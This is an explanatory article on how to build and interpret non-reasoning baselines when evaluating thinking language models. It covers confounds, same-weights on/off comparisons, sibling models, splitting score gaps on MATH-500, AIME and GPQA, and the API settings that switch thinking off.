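# Non-reasoning baselines in evaluations of thinking models: how to make and judge a paired comparison

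## Thinking models, standard models and what a baseline is for

A non-reasoning baseline is the score of a language model that answers questions directly, used for comparison with the score of a model that first reasons at length in writing. Researchers use it to work out how much of a result comes from the reasoning. Models that reason before they answer became widely available in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. Researchers have since used reasoning to explain many results, from better mathematics to less warmth in conversation. These explanations are often premature, because the two models being compared also differ in many other ways.

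### From prediction to reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HYPERTHINK*, write the probability of a whole response *r*, made of *T* tokens, to a question *q* as a product over these steps:

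$$p(r \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid r_{<t}, q)$$

$r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. A setting called the temperature controls how the software picks the next token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. At higher temperatures it draws at random among the likely ones, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so whatever it writes before its answer can change the answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on school word problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, using a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training sets). The model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out a solution first, compared with 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

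In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got a similar effect without any training. The usual prompt at the time contained a few example questions with only their final answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer is 11. A chain-of-thought prompt also includes the working (2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11), which the model imitates. When the next question was how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 and bought 6, the model answered 27 with the answer-only prompt and 9, the correct answer, with the worked example. The answer-only prompt was the baseline, and both conditions used the same weights and questions. Worked examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on a set of such problems, but much smaller models wrote fluent, illogical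 steps and did worse than with the answer-only prompt.

In that method a person supplies the pattern of reasoning. The developers of o1 used reinforcement learning instead: the model tries, a reward scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. OpenAI gave few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to continue text, and had it write 16 outputs for each question in mathematics, coding or logic, reasoning first and answer second. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases. A second reward checked that the reasoning stood between the required markers, and nobody graded the reasoning itself. Each output's reward $r_i$ then became an "advantage" relative to its group:

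$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 outputs are right, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each right output then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training shifts the weights to make the right outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 such steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs also grew much longer, although no reward depended on length.

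DeepSeek named this model R1-Zero. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through several more stages. One trained it on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, and the final one also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

Developers then built hybrid models, which let users switch thinking on or off. With thinking on, the model first generates a trace, *c* in Kim and colleagues' notation, from the question, and then generates a response from the question and *c*. With thinking off, it generates the response from the question alone, though that response may still contain worked steps.

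A *thinking model* is a language model trained to write a long reasoning text, the *reasoning trace*, before its final answer. A *standard model* answers without a separate reasoning phase. A thinking model's *counterpart* is the model it is compared with, either a standard model or the same model with thinking off. Vendors' labels don't reliably show which models are thinking models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of 38 models on a graduate economics exam, classed each model by whether it emitted a separate stream of reasoning tokens under default settings. The flag in the model catalogue showed only whether a model accepted the reasoning setting.

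### The tests that recur

Four tests turn up in most of the comparisons.

- GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Cobbe and colleagues wrote it so that each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic.
- MATH-500 has 500 competition problems with free-form answers. It goes back to Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, who tested on a representative subset of a larger collection, MATH. That collection has 12,500 problems, and the subset covers seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).
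- AIME has fifteen problems per paper and two papers a year, and every answer is a whole number. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of a year's set.
- GPQA has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry by specialists with doctorates. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, lists its three nested versions, of 546, 448 and 198 questions. Most evaluations use the smallest, GPQA Diamond, on which guessing scores 25%.

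The choice of test limits how large the gap between a thinking model and a standard model can look. DeepSeek-R1 beat its standard sibling DeepSeek-V3 by 7 points on MATH-500 (97.3% vs. 90.2%) and by 41 on AIME 2024 (79.8% vs. 39.2%). MATH-500 is the easier test, and V3's score on it left R1 little room to improve. OpenAI's launch post for o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), had already called GSM8K and MATH ineffective for telling leading models apart.

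### Baseline, pair and confound

Suppose a thinking model and a standard model answer the same 100 questions, and the thinking model gets 70 right and the standard model 60. The 60 is the *baseline*, the score against which a reader judges the 70. A *paired comparison* matches the two models' results question by question. In this example, both models get 55 questions right, the thinking model alone gets 15 right, the standard model alone gets 5 right, and both get 25 wrong. The gap of 10 is 15 minus 5.

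The pairing also shows which questions to inspect. Suppose that on 8 of those 15 questions, the standard model's work was correct up to the point where it hit its *token budget*, the maximum amount of text it may generate. Its budget was 500 tokens, while the thinking model's was 8,000. This difference is a *confound*, meaning a difference between the two conditions, other than the one under study, that could produce the result. When the standard model is rerun with 8,000 tokens, it finishes those 8 questions correctly and scores 68, which reduces the gap to 2.

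### What changes along with the thinking

Real comparisons tend to have several confounds. In OpenAI's launch post, o1 solved 74.4% of AIME 2024 with a single attempt per problem and the standard model GPT-4o solved 9.3%, although the post's text gives 12% for GPT-4o. A gap of more than 60 points is far too large to be noise, but thinking is only one of the factors that could have contributed to it. The following usually change together.

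- The weights. o1 and GPT-4o are separate models, and OpenAI did not disclose in the post what base o1 started from. Even pairs that look matched need checking. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) presents two Qwen models as trained from the same base, but their printed names give total sizes of 80 and 30 billion parameters, so either a name is wrong or the base was not shared.
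- The training data. DeepSeek-R1 scores 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended requests, and V3 scores 70.0. It would be easy to credit the reasoning. Yet R1-Zero, which had only the reinforcement learning on checkable answers, scores 24.7, and R1's largest single gain on the test came in the last training stage, which added general instructions and human preferences.
- The age of the model. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) set Japanese riddles to 19 thinking and 16 standard models, which solved 19.25% and 9.42% respectively. Accuracy also rose with release date, and thinking models are on the whole the newer ones, so some of that doubling may come from a year or two of general progress.
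- The amount of text. On a set of 2024 contest problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,793 thinking tokens on average and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximal setting for computation. Budgets can hurt the thinking side too. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) ran 77 hybrid models with thinking on and off on a counting task of growing length, and in 16 of them the thinking side ran out of its 8,192 tokens before it made the errors that would have ended the test.
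- The sampling settings. DeepSeek ran R1 at temperature 0.6, because always taking the most probable token made long outputs repeat themselves, and averaged up to 64 attempts per question (a different measure from pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds). *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* used temperature 0 for the standard models and default settings for the thinking ones.
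- The prompt and the answer format. Worked examples in the prompt consistently lowered R1's scores, so DeepSeek removed them from several tests. A standard model may need those examples, in which case either choice of prompt handicaps one side. Automatic scoring adds another risk, since a program that looks for the answer in a box can miss a correct answer written elsewhere.

### Three claims that a higher score may support

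Whether any of these differences matters depends on which claim the score is meant to support. A thinking model's higher score may be used to claim that the product is better, that training the model to reason made it better, or that writing a reasoning trace for this question made the answer better. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The product claim is the easiest to support. A buyer gets the weights, the data and the newer release date along with the thinking, so most of the confounds above are part of the product. The right baseline is the best standard model available, run as a customer would run it and with its cost counted. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of how many tokens reasoning uses, applies this baseline to Google's Gemini models, which had no standard version to compare with. It takes the accuracy and token count of the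 highest-scoring standard model on each test, and acknowledges that this mixes the effect of reasoning with general differences between model families. OpenAI's figures for o1 also support a product claim, but only against GPT-4o and only at o1's most expensive setting.

Testing the training claim requires two models that start from the same base and differ only in whether they learned to reason. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with V3 is a sibling comparison, meaning one between separately trained relatives. The two share a base but, as the AlpacaEval scores show, not the rest of their training. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, came closer to this by training the siblings themselves. They had one large hybrid model answer identical prompts with thinking on and with thinking off, then trained small models of five sizes on one set of outputs or the other. At equal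 size, the students trained on reasoning traces won 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, the largest of these students, with 14 billion parameters, scored 74.7%, against 53.6% for its sibling trained on the thinking-off outputs.

But traces are long, so training on them takes more computation. When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal computation instead of equal size, the standard students were ahead or level in most configurations, and the thinking students caught up only on open-ended tasks and at 7 billion parameters or more. Whether training to reason made the students better therefore depends here on what the comparison keeps equal. The design also doesn't control for answer quality. The large model probably answered more questions correctly with thinking on, so its thinking students may have learned from better answers as well as from the traces. These students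 were also trained to copy traces, whereas R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning.

Testing the trace claim requires a same-weights comparison, in which one model answers the same questions with thinking on and with thinking off, under the same prompt and scoring. Some models don't allow this. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from four families for cognitive biases, but thinking could be switched off only in the Claude and OpenAI families. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 thinking model rejected or ignored the request, so the study used their standard counterparts instead. Its Claude and OpenAI results therefore bear on the trace claim, but its DeepSeek and Qwen results can't separate the effect of the trace from that of training.

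A same-weights comparison reveals little about the effects of training, because turning thinking off removes the reasoning trace but doesn't change the weights. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which compared Claude with thinking on and off using questions about what other people believe, notes that Claude with thinking off is not Claude's base model.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) found that three thinking models (o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1) scored about 2 points below standard models at emotional support, and at first concluded that tuning for reasoning "actively degrades warm restraint". The paper retracted that claim after 11 comparisons, each switching thinking on and off within a single model, showed no effect. The retraction was right because the original gap came from comparing different models,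 and the paper suggests that the newer standard models may have improved for other reasons. However, the retracted claim was about training, and switching thinking on and off tests only the effect of the reasoning trace. Whether training to reason makes a model less warm is still an open question, and answering it would require matched siblings.

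## Choosing the model to compare with

Developers seldom release a thinking model with a standard model that differs only in reasoning training, so most studies use a less closely matched model. The table lists the usual counterparts. A model whose name ends in "Instruct" is a standard model trained to follow instructions, and "8B" means 8 billion parameters.

| Counterpart | Example | Holds fixed | Leaves free |
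|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights with thinking off | Qwen3-8B, on and off | Weights, and with them size, age and training data | How the developer trained the off setting, and how much reasoning its answers still contain |
| A pair trained for the purpose | Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one trained on reasoning traces and one on short answers | Starting weights and number of examples | Who wrote the training answers, how good they are, and how much computation the training takes |
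| A sibling from the same base | DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | Size and the first stage of training, on ordinary text | All later training |
| The model before reasoning training | DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3-Base | Everything up to the start of the reasoning training | Whether the earlier model can follow instructions at all |
| An unrelated or older standard model | Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | At most the approximate size | Nearly everything |

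Switching thinking off keeps the weights fixed, but other parts of the setup can change too. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 hybrids at temperature 0.6 with thinking on and 0.7 with it off. On most tests they penalised repeated tokens only with thinking off, and on one coding test they dropped an instruction from the thinking prompt. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models read the words "some" and "or", avoids the problem by using the same sampling settings throughout and changing only the empty thinking block in the template.

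Thinking can't be turned off completely in some hybrid models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five model families. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, still reasons a little at its lowest setting, "minimal", so for that family the study compares less thinking with more.

Other thinking models don't let you turn thinking off. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on single characters, ran two hybrid models with thinking on and off. Given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 with thinking off and 0.819 with it on, while Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way. The paper concludes that thinking can help when a developer has explicitly trained for it, because DeepSeek-R1-32B got 99.8% on one of the tasks. But that model always thinks, so there is no score without thinking to compare with the 99.8%, which therefore can't show that thinking helped.

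A sibling model, meaning one trained from the same base model, can serve as the baseline. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) pairs R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs (distillation), with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both come from the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Results from sibling pairs should not be averaged with results from on/off pairs, which compare a single model with thinking on and off. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how models evaluate sources, left OLMo 3.1 out of its on/off test because that model's Think and Instruct versions have separate weights.

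A raw base model is hard to use as a baseline, even when it is the model that reasoning training started from, because it only continues text and may not answer the question. Boizard and colleagues had to put three worked examples in the prompt for their base models, while the models they had trained needed none. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) instead compares six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with Instruct models. It argues that any difference in behaviour must then come from the reasoning patterns that the distilled models absorbed. That claim is too strong, at least for the 32B pair. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the distilled model were trained separately from the same base, and only the Instruct model went through that instruction training, so the difference between them reflects both kinds of training.

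Even with a well-chosen counterpart, which model scores higher can depend on the test. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explore and check more than the models they came from. The distilled models may therefore do worse on MATH-500 but better on Game of 24, a puzzle that rewards trying many combinations.

### Splitting the gap

When a study has both an off setting and a separate standard model, it can divide the total gap between them. If $S$ is the score on a test, then

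$$S_{\text{on}} - S_{\text{standard}} = (S_{\text{on}} - S_{\text{off}}) + (S_{\text{off}} - S_{\text{standard}})$$

This holds for any three numbers because $S_{\text{off}}$ cancels out. The first bracket is the gain from switching thinking on with the same weights. The second contains all the other differences between the two models, such as size, age and training data, along with the effect of any reasoning that still appears in the visible answer when thinking is off.

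Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, provide all three numbers for Qwen3-8B. On MATH-500 it scored 92.8% with thinking on and 82.9% with thinking off, and the older standard model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 59.9%. Thinking therefore appears to be worth 10 points against one counterpart and 33 against the other:

$$92.8 - 59.9 = (92.8 - 82.9) + (82.9 - 59.9) = 9.9 + 23.0$$

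On these figures, 70% of the total gap has nothing to do with the switch.

However, the 59.9 is almost certainly too low. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same model 75.5% on the full MATH collection, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives it 77.6% on MATH-500 itself. Wang and colleagues report 75.4% and 75.0% in their own later tables and don't explain the difference. The model's answers had similar average lengths in all three runs (609 to 703 tokens), so a tight token budget is an unlikely cause. A different prompt or a scoring program that missed correct answers is more plausible.

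Replacing 59.9 with 75.4 reduces the total gap from 33 points to 17 and the second bracket from 23 to 7.5. The first bracket stays at 9.9 because it doesn't include the standard model. A practical advantage of the same-weights comparison is that a mistake in testing another model can't affect it.

The next table compares Wang and colleagues' first set of scores with the Qwen team's scores for the same models. The differences are calculated from the unrounded scores.

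| Test | Measured by | On | Off | Standard | On − off | Off − standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Wang and colleagues | 92.8 | 82.9 | 59.9 | 9.9 | 23.0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen team | 97.4 | 87.4 | 77.6 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Wang and colleagues | 63.3 | 24.0 | 6.7 | 39.3 | 17.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen team | 76.0 | 29.1 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 20.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Wang and colleagues | 59.1 | 47.9 | 30.2 | 11.2 | 17.8 |
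| GPQA Diamond | Qwen team | 62.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 22.7 | 2.9 |

On GPQA Diamond the two total gaps are close (29.0 and 25.6 points), but in Wang and colleagues' results most of the gap comes from the change of model, while in the Qwen team's nearly all of it comes from thinking. The results differ most with thinking off, where Wang and colleagues' score is 8.6 points higher. The prompt may be one reason. The example prompt they print, from AIME, includes an instruction to reason step by step even with thinking off.

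It is hard to establish what the second bracket contains, but *Qwen3 Technical Report* provides some evidence in its scores for the base models, which had no instruction or reasoning training. The base of Qwen3-8B scored 60.8% on MATH, and the base of Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8%. This 11-point difference can't be subtracted from the others, because the bases were tested on a different version of MATH under different conditions. But it is large enough that a better base could account for all 9.8 points by which Qwen3-8B with thinking off beats the older model on MATH-500.

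### How warm restraint recovered

The same split explains the retraction in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*. The study measured "warm restraint", the ability to hold back advice when someone wants to be heard. Each tested model had three-turn conversations with GPT-5.5, which played a person in distress, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's restraint from 1 to 10. In one conversation, a shop owner whose friend had broken a confidence said he didn't need "a huddle script right now". GPT-5 gave him three bulleted suggestions anyway and scored 4, while GPT-4.1 offered to keep listening and scored 9.

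The retracted claim rested on three pairs of models. o3 scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 points below DeepSeek-V3.2, and GLM-Z1-9B scored 2.74 points below GLM-4-9B. (The paper's main text gives GLM-Z1-9B, rather than o1, as the third thinking model.) All three comparisons shared one confound, the difference in weights, so finding similar gaps in three families is weaker evidence than two replications would be.

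The on/off comparisons that led to the retraction tested the 11 hybrid models on about 24 to 27 matched scenarios each, for a total of 1,973 judgments. No model got significantly worse with thinking on, and three got significantly better: Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.33 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.15 and Qwen3.5-27B by 1.51. Including changes that weren't significant, five scores rose and six fell. The pooled effect was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57, so an average loss of 2 points from switching thinking on is very hard to reconcile with the data.

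The three original gaps can't be divided exactly between reasoning and other differences between the models, because reasoning can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1, for one, and the 11 hybrids are different models. If the hybrids are a fair guide, though, almost all of the 2 points come from those other differences. In the study, scores rose by 3.07 points across generations of Qwen models with roughly 27 to 32 billion parameters, and fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Comparing models from different generations can therefore produce a 2-point gap even if reasoning has no effect.

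This explains the gaps for o3 and DeepSeek-R1 well, since their counterparts are newer. It doesn't explain the gap for the GLM pair, which is the largest, since GLM-4-9B is no newer than GLM-Z1-9B. Something in how the developer trained GLM-Z1-9B may have reduced its restraint.

All these effect sizes are also rough, because the main scores come from a single judge. For a different result from the same study, an improvement of 3.46 points shrank to 1.67 when GPT-5.4 rescored it and to 1.50 when GLM-5 did.

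### Training a pair for the purpose

Researchers can train both models themselves to find out what reasoning training does. Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 mathematics examples each. One version learned only from reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, another only from short solutions in the NuminaMath collection, and the third, a hybrid, from a mixture of the two. Wang and colleagues name the raw base model as the starting point in the text of the paper, but the Instruct version in the caption to the results. The results on MATH-500 are below, with "reflection words" such as "wait" and "hmm" counted over all answers.

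| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Hybrid, thinking on | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Hybrid, thinking off | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Short solutions only | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |

Switching the hybrid's thinking off lowered its score by 8.7 points, but the version trained only on short solutions scored 33.6 points below the version trained only on traces. The answer lengths explain much of the discrepancy. With thinking off, the hybrid still wrote almost 3,000 tokens, about seven times as many as the short-solution version, and used 61% as many reflection words as it did with thinking on. The thinking block was empty, but the model reasoned in its answer. The 8.7-point drop therefore compares more reasoning with somewhat less, so it understates the benefit of reasoning over none.

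The 33.6-point gap is not a reliable estimate of the true effect, because the short-solution version scored 53.1%, far below the 75.4% that the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored in the same paper. The traces-only version leads the ordinary model by only 11 points. The short solutions had different authors from the traces, and they may have been poor teaching material for reasons other than their length.

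In Boizard and colleagues' experiment, one teacher, the hybrid Qwen3-235B-A22B, wrote both sets of answers, so authorship wasn't a problem. There were 1.6 million prompts, 1.3 million general and 300,000 mathematical. The students, Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, took 12 tests, three in each of four groups. Three other language models graded only the final answers, by majority vote. The table gives the lead, in percentage points, of the students trained on traces over those trained on the thinking-off answers.

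| Training prompts | Tests | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General, open-ended | +16.4 | +23.5 | +12.5 | +14.0 | +8.1 |
| General | General, multiple-choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| General | Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| General | Mathematics, multiple-choice | +1.3 | +14.8 | +10.6 | +21.8 | +14.7 |
| Mathematical | General, open-ended | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |
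| Mathematical | General, multiple-choice | −14.9 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +8.7 |
| Mathematical | Mathematics, open-ended | −5.3 | +3.2 | +12.0 | +14.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematical | Mathematics, multiple-choice | −8.2 | +2.2 | +7.0 | +8.4 | +7.6 |

With general training prompts, the traces helped everywhere except for the two smallest students on general multiple-choice questions. On open-ended mathematics, the gain was so large that the thinking student with 3 billion parameters (55.4%) beat the standard student with 14 billion (53.6%).

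With mathematical prompts, the thinking students did worse on open-ended general questions at every size, and the smallest scored 8.2%. The standard students had trained on the same prompts and remained competitive on general questions, so the narrow subject matter alone can't be responsible. Learning from traces in one subject seems to have made the small students worse at others, which the thinking students' scores alone could not have shown.

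Training on the traces also took a lot of computation. On general multiple-choice tests, a standard student with 7 billion parameters matched a thinking student with 3 billion while using a fifth of the training computation.

The thinking students probably also learned from better answers. *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives an idea of the difference, since the teacher scores 98.0% on MATH-500 with thinking on and 91.2% with it off, and 85.7% and 40.1% on AIME 2024. Boizard and colleagues got the same main findings with another teacher and another family of students, but that teacher is also a hybrid and may well give worse answers with thinking off.

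The experiment also cannot show what reinforcement learning would have done, because the students only copied a teacher's reasoning. A model that develops its own reasoning may learn reasoning that suits its size better than a large teacher's does, and it might not lose general ability when trained only on mathematics.

Boizard and colleagues suspect that their conclusions would hold anyway, since reinforcement learning tends to do worse than distillation in small models. They cite a comparison by DeepSeek in which a distilled model averaged 71.6 and its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 58.5. This supports distilling small models, but is little evidence on whether the two methods have the same side effects. The side effects may differ, judging by the Qwen team's results. Starting from one partly distilled 8B model, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME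 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% but left pass@64 at 90.0%. The model solved problems more reliably but did not solve more of them within 64 attempts. Further distillation instead raised accuracy to 74.4% and pass@64 to 93.3%, although the gain in pass@64 is only one problem on a 30-problem test.

### Is the off setting a fair baseline?

The main objection to same-weights comparisons, which test a thinking model against itself with thinking off, is that training the model to reason first may have damaged its ability to answer directly. If so, the comparison exaggerates the value of thinking.

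Wang and colleagues' results show that this can happen. Before hybrid training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.0% on MATH-500. After hybrid training on 140,000 examples, it scored 86.6% with thinking on but only 63.9% with thinking off. Treating the original model as the standard one gives

$$86.6 - 75.0 = (86.6 - 63.9) + (63.9 - 75.0) = 22.7 - 11.1$$

The on/off comparison shows a 22.7-point gain from thinking, but about half of that gain comes from the training having made the model worse with thinking off. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the choice of baseline even changes whether thinking appears to help. A hybrid that Wang and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5 scored 61.5% with thinking on, which is higher than its 56.5% with thinking off but lower than the ordinary Instruct model's 69.0%.

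The damage isn't inevitable, since the same 140,000 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score without thinking from 49.3% to 57.7% on MATH-500. Commercial developers also put more work into the non-thinking setting than Wang and colleagues did. After training the largest Qwen3 models to reason, the Qwen team trained them on a mix of thinking and non-thinking examples, including a curated set of direct answers on many subjects. Reinforcement learning on general tasks followed. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the smaller Qwen3 models learned both settings from the large ones, and learned to answer directly after an empty thinking block. All these models were therefore trained to answer without thinking, but whether they do it as well as a model trained only for that is unknown, because the Qwen3 report includes no such model.

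Performance with thinking on can also drop. Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 83.8% after reasoning training to 81.4% after the later training stages, while its instruction-following score with thinking on rose from 73.0% to 85.0%. A hybrid is thus a compromise in both settings. Its on/off gap may be too large if training has weakened the off setting, or too small if the model still reasons in its answers with thinking off.

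A sensible reply to the objection is to compare the thinking model with both its off setting and the best standard sibling, and to report the two gaps as a range. When no sibling exists, an older model from the same family can be used, though it is a poorer substitute. By the Qwen team's figures, Qwen3-8B with thinking on scores 22.7 points higher on GPQA Diamond than with it off, and 25.6 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the choice of baseline hardly matters there. On MATH-500 the range is 10 to 20 points, so there is little doubt that thinking helps, but the size of the gain is quite uncertain. On warm restraint the two kinds of comparison gave about 0 and −2, so the claim that reasoning does harm was premature.

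The range contains the true effect only if one comparison overestimates it and the other underestimates it, which isn't guaranteed. A damaged off setting and an outdated standard model both make thinking look better than it is, so the real effect may be smaller than either figure.

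## Switching thinking off and checking that it is off

A same-weights comparison needs a setting that stops the model from thinking. Several of the strongest models no longer have one. Others can still reason in their visible answers when thinking is off, so evaluators have to check what the setting did.

### Which models can run without thinking

Developers control thinking through a field in each request to a model. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists the values that each Claude model accepts. For GPT models, the field sets the reasoning effort, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the levels. The table shows the settings as of December 2026. Its Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen rows come from two studies, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* and *Thinking Inertia* (2026) by Lei, Lin and colleagues, so newer versions of those models may use different settings.

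| Model | Setting for no thinking | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 | None | How much the model thinks varies with the request |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | `between_tools` | Only at high effort or below; the model still writes short progress notes between tool calls |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Opus 5 | `disabled` | Only at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | `disabled` | None |
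| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | The lowest effort is `low` |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Effort `none` | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | The lowest level is `low` |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | The lowest level, `minimal`, still allows a little reasoning |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Thinking disabled in the request | None known |
| Qwen3 hybrids | `enable_thinking` set to false | None known |
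| Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning disabled in the request | Tested through the hosting company Together AI |

Leaving out the thinking field is risky because the default varies by model. A script that omits it runs Claude Opus 4.8 without thinking and Claude Opus 5 with it. OpenAI's defaults also vary. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page for developers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, GPT-5.1 doesn't reason by default, while earlier models default to medium effort and don't support `none`.

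The thinking setting also restricts other settings. Haiku 5.5 accepts `disabled` only up to high effort, so a fair on/off comparison has to hold effort at high or below on both sides. OpenAI's newer models accept a temperature only when the effort is `none`, so a researcher who sets temperature 0 with thinking off can't match it with thinking on. The simplest remedy is to use the default temperature for both, which current Claude models require.

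The name of a setting is weak evidence of what it does. In *reasoning_effort*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes sending `minimal` to Gemini 3 Flash through an OpenAI-compatible interface. The interface rejected the value and listed `none` among the valid ones, although `minimal` is the lowest level in Google's own interface. Researchers who sent `none` through the compatible interface could easily call their baseline non-thinking without knowing whether the model had stopped thinking.

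### Reading the reasoning tokens

The first check is the number of reasoning tokens the provider billed for each question. An empty thinking field doesn't show that thinking was off, because current Claude models return one by default. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* explains that the reasoning still took place and the API only withheld the text. The customer pays for all of the reasoning. When the API does return text, it is a summary by another model, so its word count doesn't show how much reasoning took place.

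Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, made this check in a study of multiple-choice questions. They tested 27 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, on ten question sets covering subjects such as medicine, physics and industrial sensors. There were about 4,300 questions and 480,927 evaluations, each scored from a single answer at temperature 0. Every configuration had up to 4,096 tokens for its answer. Reasoning had a separate budget of 1,024 tokens at the low setting, 8,192 at medium and 24,576 at high.

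The logs showed that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 used no reasoning tokens on any question when the request specified none. GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions, averaging 1,369 tokens on those questions. Microsoft's page lists GPT-5 among the models that don't support `none`, which may explain this. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no off setting. Preet and colleagues therefore used GPT-5 and Gemini only to compare budgets. Scores below are percentages of questions answered correctly, and gains are in percentage points.

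| Model | None requested | Low | Medium | Gain, none to medium | Gain, low to medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.20 | 73.37 | 73.94 | 12.74 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.11 | 68.11 | 70.22 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56.16 (still reasoned at times) | 72.54 | 73.02 | 16.86 (not a clean comparison) | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not available | – | – | – | 2.02 |

If reasoning helps, a baseline that sometimes reasons scores too high, which makes the measured gain too small. The stray reasoning would then have lowered GPT-5's figure of 16.86, the largest in the table. We can't tell by how much from these numbers, because GPT-5 may have reasoned on exactly the questions where reasoning made the most difference.

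Preet and colleagues conclude that turning reasoning on matters a great deal and that enlarging the budget matters little. This fits GPT-5.4 well but not Claude Sonnet 4, which used 406 reasoning tokens per question at the low setting, scored the same as with none, and improved only with the larger budget. The study has only two clean comparisons, and they disagree, so it can't support a general rule about where the benefit comes from.

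The budgets are also a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. At the medium setting, the four models used between 7% and 20% of the 8,192 tokens available. Raising the budget eightfold added only 342 to 788 reasoning tokens per question, so the small gains are unsurprising.

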